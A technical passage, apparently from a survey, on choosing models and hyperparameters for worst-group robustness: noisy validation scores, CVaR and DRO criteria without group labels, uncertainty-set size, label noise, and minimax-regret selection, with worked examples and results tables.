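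Average accuracy is a sensible substitute for worst-group accuracy only if it ranks the candidates in roughly the same order. On BiasedSST, the worst group may have had only about 23 validation sentences, which would give its accuracy a standard error of about ten points, but selecting by average error still did far worse than the group-label oracle.

A balanced validation set makes it more likely that selecting by mean accuracy will work nearly as well as using group labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 90.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a method that uses validation group labels, and 89.3% with a version that ignores them and selects by mean validation accuracy. The paper attributes the small loss partly to the validation set's fairly even coverage of groups. The second version also changed how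 the method weighted its training data, so the 1.6-point difference does not measure the effect of selection alone.

### Averaging several bad groups

A compromise is to average the accuracies of the M worst groups. Averaging three fixed groups reduces the standard error by a factor of √3 if their errors are independent and equally large. *Stylized Meta-Album* recommends M = 3 for data with many groups. Its experiments combine K classes with K artistic styles, so K = 2, 4 and 8 give 4, 16 and 64 groups.

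The main test used one training method, which discards examples until all groups are the same size, on six image collections. For each collection and number of groups, the experimenters tuned the hyperparameters by three different criteria. They then measured worst-group test accuracy over 50 runs, made up of ten selections of classes and styles with five random seeds each. Averaged over the six collections, the results are:

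| Number of groups | Tuned by plain accuracy | Tuned by worst group | Tuned by three worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62.3% | 63.9% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 65.9% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| 64 | 43.8% | 43.3% | 47.3% |

The three-group average was the best criterion on five of the six collections with 64 groups but on only two with 16, so the evidence for switching to it at 16 groups is weak. Most of the four-point gain at 64 groups comes from two collections, birds (from 84.2% to 94.2%) and plants (from 59.5% to 66.9%).

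Noise may have affected the hyperparameter search more than the choice among finished checkpoints, because the search used earlier scores to decide which settings to try next. On the hardest collections, many settings had a worst-group accuracy near zero, so the search could not use their scores to tell which were better.

Averaging also changes the target. Suppose one model has 40% accuracy on its worst group and 90% on the rest, while another has 60% on every group. Averaged over their three worst groups, they score 73% and 60%, so the criterion picks the first model even though its worst-group accuracy is 20 points lower. Marchenko and Somov are more sceptical of smoothing for a related reason. When they repeated their comparisons on separate halves of the CivilComments data, only 60% of the differences in worst-group score that stood out from noise on one half held on the other, compared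 with 89% for mean balanced accuracy. Smoothed versions of the minimum held up better, but only because they ranked the prompts almost as the mean did. Three groups are still a small share of 64, but when there are only six or eight, the average of a few may not be a good guide to the worst.

### Stopping only when the drop is larger than the noise

Another remedy is to ignore declines that chance could explain. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, use such a rule to decide how many levels to add to a tree-shaped classifier. It works with inferred groups, but the arithmetic is the same for known ones. If p* is the highest worst-group accuracy so far and n the size of the worst group, they continue as long as the new score is at least

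p* − 1.96 √(p*(1 − p*)/n)

When a score falls below this limit, the procedure stops and returns the level with the highest score. With p* = 80% and n = 133, the tolerance is 6.8 points, so one unlucky measurement rarely ends the process, but a real decline of five points may not end it either. The tolerance makes the decision to stop less sensitive to noise, but it doesn't do the same for the final choice, which still depends on the highest score.

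The rule suits a tree with few levels better than a run with 50 checkpoints, because the running best over many checkpoints tends to be a lucky score. After 50 independent checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 80%, p* would be about 88% and the limit about 82%. A checkpoint scoring 80% would then fail the test even though the model had not got worse. A better test for checkpoints would compare the new one with the current best on the same examples, using the standard error of the difference, √d/n.

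### More seeds, more data and a fresh test

Retraining with different random seeds reduces a different kind of noise, the variation between training runs. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) compared six methods of training under privacy constraints on three datasets. In 17 of the 18 combinations of method and dataset, worst-group accuracy varied more between seeds than average accuracy did. For the best method on CelebA, the standard deviation was 2.9 points for worst-group accuracy and 0.9 points for average accuracy.

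Averaging five seeds would reduce the 2.9-point variation between seeds to 1.3 points. But if every run is evaluated on the same 133 validation examples, much of the 3.5-point sampling error remains. If all of that error is shared across runs, the combined error falls only from 4.5 points for one run to 3.7 for the mean of five. Running several seeds is therefore most useful for comparing hyperparameters, where one lucky run could make a poor setting look good. It does not help to choose a checkpoint within a run.

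More validation data from the rare groups reduces the sampling error. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples, or 532 instead of 133, and getting it down to one percentage point at 80% accuracy takes 1,600. If the group makes up 2% of the population, collecting 532 members at random means labelling about 26,600 examples. Searching specifically for members of the group, where possible, takes much less labelling. Over-representing them does not distort worst-group accuracy, because each group's accuracy is computed separately.

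*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a validation set with two minority examples. The study selected models by the average of the group accuracies, and warns that a large hyperparameter search may find a model that gets both examples right by chance. A model that guesses randomly between two classes gets both right a quarter of the time. If 20 such models guess independently, at least one will almost certainly get both right.

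Testing the chosen model once on a fresh test set removes the bias that comes from reporting the validation score used to select it. This cannot improve the choice, and the measured worst-group accuracy still tends to be too low because it is the lowest of several noisy group accuracies. One can avoid this second bias by identifying the worst group on the validation data and reporting that group's test accuracy. The result is an unbiased estimate for that group, but it may overstate worst-group accuracy if another group is truly worse.

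The worst-group score can rise much less than the accuracy of the group that was originally worst. In the multilingual experiment, Amharic had the lowest accuracy under the starting prompt, and Marchenko and Somov had named it as the likely worst language before collecting the data. One new prompt raised its balanced accuracy by 6.1 points. German then became the lowest, after a drop small enough to be noise, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points and the gain was no longer significant. Publishing the test accuracy and sample size of every group would let readers see both changes.

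## Can a robust model be selected without knowing the groups?

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires a validation set with a group label for every example. Many robust training methods are meant for data without these labels, yet researchers often test them on a checkpoint chosen using the labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, compares methods that train with and without group labels but selects every method's checkpoint by worst-group accuracy.

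Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, tested model selection without group labels, on models also trained without them. They trained classifiers on CelebA for 30 epochs, with ten random seeds per method, and saved a checkpoint after every epoch. They defined 16 overlapping groups by pairing blond or non-blond hair with each of eight attributes, such as male, old or wavy-haired. The study compared the group-label oracle with three selection rules that ignore groups: highest average accuracy, lowest CVaR with α = 0.2, and lowest CVaR-DORO. CVaR-DORO discards the 0.5% of examples with the highest loss, as possible outliers, before computing CVaR. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set.

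| Training method | Group-label oracle | Highest average accuracy | Lowest CVaR | Lowest CVaR-DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 53.9% | 45.8% | 44.8% | 44.5% |
| CVaR | 49.9% | 39.3% | 38.7% | 38.8% |
| CVaR-DORO | 72.2% | 45.4% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| χ²-DRO | 63.4% | 20.7% | 21.4% | 25.5% |
| χ²-DORO | 65.4% | 22.1% | 29.8% | 23.6% |

(The χ² methods limit the mean squared deviation of the weights from one, where CVaR limits the largest weight.)

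With the oracle, CVaR-DORO beats ordinary training by 18 points. Under each of the other three rules, ordinary training does better, though by only 0.4 points when checkpoints are selected by average accuracy. The CVaR-DORO checkpoints selected with the oracle had a mean average accuracy of 92.9%, compared with 95.6% for those selected by average accuracy, so selecting for the highest average accuracy misses the robust checkpoints. Selection also matters more for these methods. With slightly different settings, CVaR-DORO's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 16.8 points between epochs of the same run, about twice that of ordinary training.

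The 72.2% also partly depends on group labels because Zhai and colleagues used worst-group accuracy to choose α and the share of discarded examples. After they tuned its α to 0.1, CVaR training reached 66.4% under the oracle, compared with 49.9% in the table. The differences between the group-free rules on the χ² methods mean little because some of those results have 95% intervals of about ±12 points.

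Other experiments also suggest that average accuracy is a risky substitute. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that three methods that train without group labels, including CVaR, lost much of their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA when their hyperparameters were tuned for average validation accuracy. According to *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024), many methods that infer groups for training did worse than ordinary training on CelebA when early stopping used average accuracy. By contrast, the balanced Waterbirds validation set was enough for the method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, which lost only 1.6 points without group labels.

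### Why can CVaR favour the worse model?

CVaR looks like a natural replacement for worst-group loss because it can bound it from above. If every group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, then

max_g L_g ≤ CVaR_α

since no group of that size can have a higher mean loss than the worst fraction α of the examples. A low CVaR therefore guarantees a low worst-group loss. But the model with the lower bound need not be the model with the lower loss. Take ten examples, two of them in group G and eight in the other group, with α = 0.2:

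| | Losses in G | Losses in the other group | CVaR | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8, 0.8 | 0 on all eight | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 0.1, 0.1 | 1 on two, 0 on six | 1.0 | 0.25 |

CVaR picks A, although A's worst-group loss is more than three times B's. A's two worst examples are exactly group G, so the bound is tight. B's two worst examples belong to a group of eight, and the other six bring the group's mean loss down to 0.25. Certified error can misrank models in the same way, because it is also an upper bound whose slack varies between models.

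Zhai and colleagues give this as the reason CVaR selected badly on CelebA. The argument is sound, but the bound did not apply in their experiment, because with α = 0.2 it covers only groups that make up at least a fifth of the data. Judging by the training images, six of the 16 groups are that large, and none of them are blond. Blond men make up 0.85% of the images. A model with a loss of 1 on every blond man and 0 on everyone else would have a worst-group loss of 1 but a CVaR of about 0.04.

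Lowering α to 0.0085 would restore the bound. The score would then be the mean loss on about 170 of the 19,867 validation images, but these could just as easily be blurred photographs or people whose hair colour is hard to judge as images of blond men.

### What happens when the score counts errors?

Accuracy is what matters in the final test, so one might compute CVaR with the zero-one loss. This makes the score almost useless for selection. If a model's error rate is below α, the worst fraction α of the examples contains all its mistakes and some correct predictions, and the mean loss there is the error rate divided by α. If the error rate is α or more, every example in the worst fraction is a mistake, and the mean is 1. Hence

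CVaR_α = min(error rate / α, 1)

as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) show in *Boosted CVaR Classification*. With α = 0.2, error rates of 5%, 8%, 30% and 40% become scores of 0.25, 0.4, 1 and 1. The order is the same as for average accuracy, except that the two worst models now tie. At α = 0.0085, every model with an average accuracy below 99.15% would score 1, which includes all the models in the CelebA table.

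The CVaR rules in that table did not always agree with average accuracy, so they must have used a continuous loss. A continuous loss such as cross-entropy distinguishes confident mistakes from narrow ones, but it does not account for whether the mistakes fall in one group or are spread across all of them.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had already proved a more general result. Their adversary may choose any weights r = q/p for which

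E_p[f(r)] ≤ δ

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. This family of limits includes the KL divergence, for which f(r) = r log r. Let R(θ) be the ordinary error rate of a model and R_adv(θ) its highest error rate under any permitted weights. Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

1. If R_adv(θ₁) is below 1, then R_adv(θ₁) < R_adv(θ₂) exactly when R(θ₁) < R(θ₂).
2. If R_adv(θ₁) equals 1, then R_adv equals 1 for every model whose ordinary error rate is at least as high as that of θ₁.

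Both parts also hold on a finite sample. Under zero-one loss, examples differ only in whether the model classifies them correctly. Because f is convex, spreading a given total weight evenly over the misclassified examples gives the smallest divergence. The adversary can therefore choose only the total, and the highest total allowed depends on how many examples are misclassified, not on which ones. Under a KL limit of 0.5, for instance, every model with a 5% error rate has a worst-case error of about 38%, and every model with a 10% error rate has one of about 50%.

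Hu, Niu and colleagues point out that choosing hyperparameters by R_adv therefore amounts to choosing them by ordinary accuracy. The limit of log 10 that Michel and colleagues use for their filter would be even less informative here, because an adversary free to choose any weights within that limit could push the error of any model that is wrong on a tenth of the data to 100%.

Randomised models are an exception. Suppose that five classifiers are each wrong on 10% of the data, but no two of them on the same example. With α = 0.1, each has a zero-one CVaR of 1. Picking one of the five at random for every prediction leaves the average accuracy at 90%, but the chance of a mistake on any example is at most 20%, so the CVaR falls to 0.2. In *Boosted CVaR Classification*, Zhai and colleagues train a series of such models and use a linear program to find the mixing probabilities with the lowest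 CVaR. One could apply the same program to saved checkpoints, but checkpoints from a single run tend to make the same mistakes, so mixing them would gain little.

### How much does the theorem rule out?

In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues take the theorem to imply that, without group labels, "no strategy can be provably better" than choosing the model with the highest average accuracy. They mean that for any other rule, there are some groups for which it chooses a model no better than the one with the highest average accuracy.

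That is true, but it is a weak statement and doesn't need the theorem. If the groups are large random samples of the data, every group has the same accuracy as the whole, so the model with the highest average accuracy also has the highest worst-group accuracy. But suppose that average accuracy picks model M, another rule picks model N, and one group contains the examples that N gets right and M gets wrong, while a second group contains all the rest. Then M has a worst-group accuracy of zero, and N does better as long as it gets anything right in the second group. So neither rule is better for all possible groups.

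The formula for zero-one CVaR does support a stronger claim, about guarantees. If all we know is that every group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, the worst-group error could be as high as min(error rate/α, 1). The model with the lowest average error then has the best guarantee, and no group-free rule can improve on it. But a model with the best guarantee need not be the best model for the groups that actually exist:

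| | Errors in 100 examples | Highest possible error in any group of 20 or more | Errors in the actual group of 20 | Errors in the other 80 | Actual worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 10 | 50% | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Model N | 12 | 60% | 3 | 9 | 15% |

The theorem covers only scores in which the adversary can weight each example freely and the loss counts errors. Other selection rules can give different results. On the film reviews, for example, Minmax selection reached 31% worst-group accuracy, while selection by average error reached 0%.

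Zhai and colleagues concluded that a rule with a provable advantage needs prior knowledge of the groups or reasonable assumptions about them, and they left selection without group labels as an open question. Their conclusion follows from either reading. Four years later, in the thesis *Contextures*, Zhai (2025) still describes generalising well under a shift in the data as "extremely hard" and adds that heuristics such as reweighting usually do not work as expected.

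### Restricting the adversary

One such assumption is that the adversary may not weight each example separately. Hu, Niu and colleagues divide the data into categories and require all examples in a category to have the same weight. If the mean squared deviation of the weights from one is at most δ, and δ is not too large, the worst-case error is

R + √δ · (standard deviation of the error rate across categories)

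with larger categories counting for more in the standard deviation. Suppose there are two equally large categories and δ = 0.5. A model with error rates of 0% and 20% has an average error of 10% and a worst-case error of 17.1%. A model that is wrong on 12% of both has a worst-case error of 12%. The restricted score prefers the second model even though its average error is higher, which a score with free weights could never do.

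The restriction also helped in training. On a dataset of letters, with the classes as categories, a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way had a worst-case error of 36.6% under this kind of adversary. Training against free weights reduced this to 34.7%, and training against category weights reduced it to 22.5%, while average error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. But someone has to supply the categories, so this is not yet a method for unknown groups.

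A learned adversary replaces the list of categories with a neural network. The same parameters determine all the weights, so it cannot change the weight of one sentence without also affecting similar ones. For example, two sentiment classifiers might each make 50 mistakes in 1,000 reviews. The first misclassifies exactly the 50 reviews in which the phrase "so ," contradicts the usual pattern, while the second makes its mistakes at random. An adversary that can weight each review independently, with a KL limit of 0.5, raises the weighted error of both to 38%. An adversary that can only recognise the phrase and the label still raises the first classifier's error to 38%, but leaves the second's near 5%.

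Minmax therefore assumes that a network can learn to recognise the groups that matter from the input and the label. If the adversary is too simple to recognise a group, the score does not reflect the model's failure on it. But an adversary flexible enough to pick out every mistake approaches the free weights of the theorem, and the score then approaches average accuracy. Michel and colleagues' saved adversaries learned from the training set, so it is hard for them to pick out individual mistakes on validation data. Their 2022 version of the criterion uses zero-one loss, so any advantage over average accuracy must come from the limits on its adversaries.

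### Groups inferred by the model

Another option is to guess the groups and compute worst-group accuracy on the guessed groups. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) clusters the training images by their visual features, assigns the validation images to the same clusters, and tunes the model on the resulting groups. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* uses accuracy on inferred groups to decide when to stop training early.

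A simpler stand-in is worst-class accuracy, which *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses when group labels are missing. Class labels are always available, but a class's accuracy can hide poor accuracy on a small group within it. Blond men make up 5.7% of the blond people in the CelebA training set. In a validation set with the same proportions, raising accuracy on blond men from 40% to 80% would raise accuracy on the blond class by only 2.3 points.

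To find out how well inferred groups work as a validation score, one has to compare them with the true ones. Garg and colleagues did this for their tree-shaped classifier, which infers groups from its own early mistakes:

1. Train the network for one to three epochs.
2. Divide the training images of each class into an easy branch, which the network classifies correctly, and a hard branch, which it gets wrong.
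3. Train the network to predict both the class and the branch. A task with two classes then has four possible outputs.
4. Sort the validation images by predicted output, and take the lowest accuracy of any of these sets as the score.

They used the score for early stopping, for tuning hyperparameters and for choosing the depth of the tree. They also measured its rank correlation with true worst-group accuracy over the epochs of training:

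| Dataset | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.92 |
| Coloured digits | 0.90 |
| Waterbirds | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.71 |
| Digits with few eights | 0.43 |

Without any group labels, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on CelebA and 88.0% on Waterbirds, about three points below group DRO on each. The CelebA result is far above the 45% in the *DORO* study, although Garg and colleagues used a larger network and only four groups.

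The correlations are encouraging, but they are computed over whole training runs. A rise in both measures during the early epochs would produce a high correlation even if the score could not tell the best few checkpoints apart.

The score also measures something slightly different from worst-group accuracy. Each output belongs to one class, so its accuracy is the share of images assigned to it that belong to that class. Suppose one checkpoint assigns 100 images to the hard blond branch, 70 of them correctly, and another assigns 50, 45 of them correctly. The second scores 90% instead of 70%, yet it may misclassify 25 blond people whom the first classified correctly. Those 25 count as mistakes in one of the non-blond branches, but those branches are so much larger that their accuracy hardly changes. Fixed clusters avoid this because every checkpoint is evaluated on the same groups.

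Whether the hard branch captures the minority depends on how strongly the network relies on the shortcut at the start. Let ρ be the share of images for which the shortcut gives the correct label, and ε the share of predictions that depart from the shortcut. Garg and colleagues show that minority images then make up a fraction

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

of the early mistakes. With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this is 72%, although the minority is only 5% of the data. With ε = 0.2, it falls to 17%, and most of the hard branch consists of ordinary images that the network happened to get wrong.

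This probably explains the low correlation on the digits with few eights. Ordinary training already reaches 93.9% worst-group accuracy there, so the network learns many of the rare eights early and puts them in the easy branch. Garg and colleagues infer that the score works even when some images are misplaced, because their method reached 93.7%. But ordinary training does just as well, so a bad choice of checkpoint may not have been able to lower accuracy much.

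### Selecting by information

Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, tried a score that estimates how much a classifier's output reveals about the label after subtracting whatever a nuisance, such as the background of a photograph, could reproduce. The score does not use accuracy. It applies to the subset of images where the least information remains, which an automatic search finds without group labels.

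On Waterbirds, Mansouri used the score to choose the strength of a training penalty from five values, including zero. The rule chose the setting with the highest information score among those whose validation loss was within one standard error of the lowest. In all five training runs, it chose the same setting as validation loss alone would have. Compared with no penalty, average accuracy rose by 2.1 points and the information measure improved, but worst-group accuracy fell from 55.7% to 43.1%.

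Most of the shortfall seems to come from the first step, shortlisting models by low average loss, rather than from the information score. Even the group-label oracle reached only 44.2% when Mansouri used it to choose among the same shortlisted settings. Mansouri designed this comparison after seeing earlier test results, and it covers a single dataset, so it is weak evidence against information scores in general. Mansouri recommends leaving the penalty at zero when neither group labels nor a specific information target is available.

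## Which settings can a worst-case score not choose?

The selection rules so far compare models against one uncertainty set, but some hyperparameters, such as the perturbation limit, the KL limit and the CVaR fraction α, define the set itself. A worst-case score is little help in choosing them, because changing any of them also changes how the score is calculated.

Let R_r(θ) be the worst-case loss of model θ over a set of size r, and let θ_r be the model that minimises it. For a smaller size s,

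R_s(θ_s) ≤ R_s(θ_r) ≤ R_r(θ_r)

The first step holds because θ_s is the best model for the smaller set, and the second because the larger set contains every option in the smaller one. So if each run reports its own worst-case loss, the run with the weakest adversary wins. At size zero the set contains only the original distribution, and the winner is ordinary average-loss training. (On held-out data the first step can fail, since no run finds the exact minimum, but the second still gives weak adversaries a head start.)

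Pooling the adversaries creates the opposite problem. Here are three invented models, each trained on a set of a different size:

| | Worst error, small set | Worst error, medium set | Worst error, large set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the small set | 10% | 40% | 90% |
| Trained on the medium set | 15% | 25% | 80% |
| Trained on the large set | 45% | 50% | 60% |

The models score 10%, 25% and 60% on their own sets, and the first one wins. They score 90%, 80% and 60% against the adversaries from all three runs, and the last one wins. Without the large set, the other two would have scored 40% and 25% against the pooled adversaries, and the middle model would have won. The most extreme setting in the search therefore decides the outcome, even if it describes conditions the model will never meet.

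Michel and colleagues avoid this by applying the same KL limit to every run, but they then cannot use their pooled score to choose the limit, which they leave to the experimenter.

The training data cannot supply the limit either. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, assume that a model will meet a mixture in which a share 1 − ε* of the cases comes from the training distribution and a share ε* from any other distribution. Every training example comes from the first part, so the data reveal nothing about ε*. If the designer guesses a share ε, the worst-case loss is

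(1 − ε) · (mean loss) + ε · (highest loss)

where the highest loss is taken over a bounded region that contains most of the data. For a model with a mean loss of 0.4 and a highest loss of 3.0, this gives 0.66 at ε = 0.1 and 1.7 at ε = 0.5. It rises with ε for every model whose losses are not all equal, so minimising it over ε would always return zero.

Sometimes even a fixed set does not determine the score. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies linear models whose inputs may later shift in directions that never varied during training. Different explanations can then fit the training data equally well but imply different losses after the shift. The paper therefore takes the worst case over those explanations too.

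### How do researchers set the size?

Something outside the minimax game has to fix the size of the uncertainty set. For perturbed images, that is human perception, and the set should cover changes that a person would not notice. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, point out that a cap on each pixel does this badly. A low cap leaves out other changes that are just as hard to see, while a broad set may include plainly visible ones. In their view, robust optimisation moves the original problem into the definition of the set without solving it.

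When group labels are available, worst-group accuracy can be used to choose settings. Chen and colleagues did this on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, which they divided into 16 groups by label and the identity mentioned. For each training method, they kept the ε with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The chosen values were 0.45 for their own method, which adds the highest-loss term to group DRO, 0.05 for CVaR and 0.5 for a χ² limit. Worst-group test accuracy was 51.6%, 23.0% and 24.7%, respectively, compared with 45.6% for plain group DRO and 2.2% for average-loss training.

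They call this minimax validation selection. It can work because the minimum is taken over known groups, not over the set whose size is being chosen. As a result, the CVaR and χ² models needed group labels for tuning, although they train without them. Chen and colleagues chose the epoch with the lowest mean validation loss. Average error was a poor stopping rule for robust models on the film reviews, so these figures may understate what the methods can do.

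A second experiment shows how much the choice of metric can matter. Chen and colleagues predicted California house prices, training on the eastern half of the data and testing on the westernmost fifth. They tuned each method by cross-validation on blocks of the eastern region, using mean absolute error. For comparison, they also used the test set as an oracle, choosing the setting with the lowest average error on the worst 2% of test houses. The table gives the average error on that worst 2%.

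| Method | Tuned in the east | Tuned on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' method | $238,900 | $212,300 |
| Wasserstein limit | $265,000 | $225,500 |
| CVaR | $272,500 | $264,700 |
| KL limit | $276,400 | $224,100 |
| Ridge regression | $276,600 | $239,900 |

With settings chosen by the oracle, ridge regression (average-loss training with a penalty on large parameters) nearly matched the best robust method tuned without the oracle. The KL method improved by more than $50,000 and moved from fourth place to second, but the method with a χ² limit hardly changed. The oracle search also covered a wider range of settings, so the gains do not come only from better information. Still, validation blocks from the east could not show how large a shift to expect in the west.

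For CVaR, the bound on worst-group loss suggests setting α to the smallest group's share of the data, which is about 0.008 on CelebA. When Zhai and colleagues varied α in the *DORO* study, both of their methods reached their highest worst-group accuracy at α = 0.25, about 30 times the theoretical value. Accuracy was lower at 0.3.

The size of the training batches may be part of the reason. In a batch of 400 images, the worst 0.8% is about three images, while the worst quarter is 100. Outliers are another likely reason, at least for methods that do not discard them. Zhai and colleagues suspect that about 0.5% of CelebA images are outliers, because discarding that share worked best. Those images could make up more than half of the worst 0.8%, but at most 2% of the worst quarter.

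### Outliers and label noise

A worst-case score cannot distinguish an example that the model gets wrong from one whose label is wrong. Suppose that 2% of the validation labels are wrong and two models always predict the true label. Model A gives it a probability of 99%, and model B 70%. On the mislabelled examples, A has a cross-entropy of 4.6 and B only 1.2, so selecting by CVaR with α = 0.02 would choose B, even though A has the lower mean loss (0.10, compared with 0.37 for B).

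The same problem affects training. Zhai and colleagues demonstrated it on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend within two years. CVaR and χ² training were less accurate than average-loss training, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply between epochs. They then trained an average-loss model, deleted the 200 training examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of 5,049. On the remaining data, both robust methods became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels brought back the low accuracy and instability, but hardly affected average-loss training. The label-flipping result is the stronger evidence, because the deleted examples may have included people whose cases were merely hard to predict.

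No algorithm can always tell real cases from outliers. Zhai and colleagues prove this with a construction in which one model is very bad on a few examples and another is slightly bad on all of them. For example, suppose the first model has a loss of 5 on 1% of the data and 0 on the rest, and the second has a loss of 0.2 everywhere. The dataset looks the same whether the 1% are real cases or outliers. If they are real, the first model's CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.5 and the second's is 0.2, so the second model is better. If they are outliers, the first model is better because it has zero loss on the clean data.

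The score therefore can't be used to choose the share of examples to discard as outliers either. Discarding more of the highest losses never raises the score, so selecting for a low score would favour discarding as many examples as the search allows. The best share also varied widely between datasets, from 20% on COMPAS to 0.5% or 1% on CelebA.

A learned adversary offers some protection against label noise, because it is less able to single out unrelated examples. In their 2022 study of ratio adversaries, Michel and colleagues replaced some of the training labels in the film-review task with random ones. At 10% noise, average test accuracy fell from about 85% to 65% for methods that weight each example by its loss, but by only about five points for the ratio adversary's model. The task has two classes, so a random label is right about half the time, and the 20-point drop came from roughly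 5% wrong labels.

This test used one setting per method, so a smaller uncertainty set might have made the loss-based methods less fragile. The experimenters also selected checkpoints by worst-group validation accuracy but reported average accuracy, so some of the drop could reflect which checkpoint they kept.

### Can an adversary search too well?

In principle, a large enough neural adversary could learn nearly the same weights as the loss-based methods and have the same weakness. Michel and colleagues suspected that the classifier prevents this by changing while the adversary learns. They tested this on a toy problem with two domains, one of them very rare, using a linear classifier and an adversary that was either linear or a small network with two or four hidden units. Worst-group accuracy fell when the adversary took more steps between classifier updates, and it fell further with larger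 adversaries.

Under the minimax objective, a better inner maximum should help. The contrary result makes sense if the set was too large from the start and the unfinished search kept the adversary away from the set's worst members. In that case, the number of adversary steps implicitly limits the set and, like any other such limit, needs an external criterion. A pooled score could easily choose the wrong number, because the run with the most adversary steps would tend to produce both the hardest tests and the model best prepared for them. The evidence comes from very small models, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in practice.

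### Is the highest loss the right target?

Even with a suitable set, the highest loss can be a poor guide if some groups are harder than others. Suppose that the lowest loss any model can achieve is 0.40 in group A and 0.05 in group B, and that we have two models to choose from:

| | Loss in A | Loss in B | Highest loss | Excess in A | Excess in B | Highest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
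| Model 2 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The highest loss picks model 1, which improves group A by 0.02 and makes group B worse by 0.27. The excess over the achievable loss, called regret, picks model 2. For a distribution q, the regret of a model is

Regret_q(θ) = L_q(θ) − min_θ′ L_q(θ′)

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose training for the lowest worst-case regret. Their simplest example is a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability μ between ½ and 1. The model predicts a number f, and its loss is the squared difference from the outcome, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The expected loss is

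(f − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The second term is noise that no prediction can remove, and it is largest for a fair coin. Minimising the highest loss gives f = ½, the best prediction for the fair coin, but the regret is ¼ if the coin always lands heads. Minimising the highest regret gives f = ¾, which is never more than ¼ away from μ, so the regret is at most 1/16. This choice raises the worst-case loss from ¼ to 5/16.

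Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where minimizing the highest regret arguably selects the wrong model. In a version with concrete numbers, one model has losses of 0.50 and 0.90 on two distributions, and a second has losses of 0.51 and 0.40. A third has a loss of 0 on the first distribution but is useless on the second. The lowest achievable losses are therefore 0 and 0.40, so the highest regrets of the first two models are 0.50 and 0.51. Minimizing the highest regret selects the first model, whose loss is 0.01 lower than the second model's on the first distribution but more than twice as high on the other.

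In *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) fit a separate model to each known group and subtract its loss from the shared model's loss on that group. In linear regression, the shared model's loss on a group is a distance between the shared coefficients and the group's own best coefficients, plus the group's noise variance σ². Group DRO minimises the highest group loss, so one very noisy group can dominate the objective even when the shared model already fits that group well. Subtracting the separate model's loss removes σ² and leaves only the distance.

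Others use regret to evaluate models. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) judges two robust methods by their excess loss in the environment where the model will be used. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies agents that learn a goal that fits their training but fails elsewhere. It proves that an agent is within ε of optimal under every mix of environments exactly when it is within ε of the lowest worst-case regret. This equivalence requires that one agent can be near-optimal everywhere. When the best model differs between groups, even the lowest worst-case regret may be large.

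### Estimating the achievable loss

Regret has to be estimated, and the estimate can be too high or too low. A large network can bring its training loss on a single group close to zero. If that loss is the baseline, regret is nearly the same as loss, so using regret instead changes almost nothing. Measuring the baseline on held-out data avoids this, but a separate model trained on a small group, such as the 56 Waterbirds images of waterbirds on land, may do badly. The baseline is then too high, which makes the estimated regret too low for the group that robust training should protect.

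This can reverse the choice between the two models above. Suppose the 0.40 in group A reflects poor data, such as blurred photographs, and better data would allow a loss of 0.10. The highest regret is then 0.31 for model 1 and 0.33 for model 2, so choosing by regret now gives model 1, as choosing by highest loss does.

Cost is another obstacle. Agarwal and Zhang prove that, with n examples and weights no larger than B, their method comes within about B/√n of the lowest possible worst-case regret. But they assume a finite list of reweightings, and the method needs the best model for each one. A cheaper estimate would take the lowest loss that any saved checkpoint reaches under each adversary. The ranking of two checkpoints can then depend on a third:

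| | Loss in group A | Loss in group B | Highest regret without R | Highest regret with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint P | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Checkpoint Q | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Checkpoint R | 0.50 | 0.05 | – | 0.30 |

Without R, the rule keeps Q. Adding R makes it keep P, even though R has the highest regret of the three, because R's low loss in group B changes the baseline.

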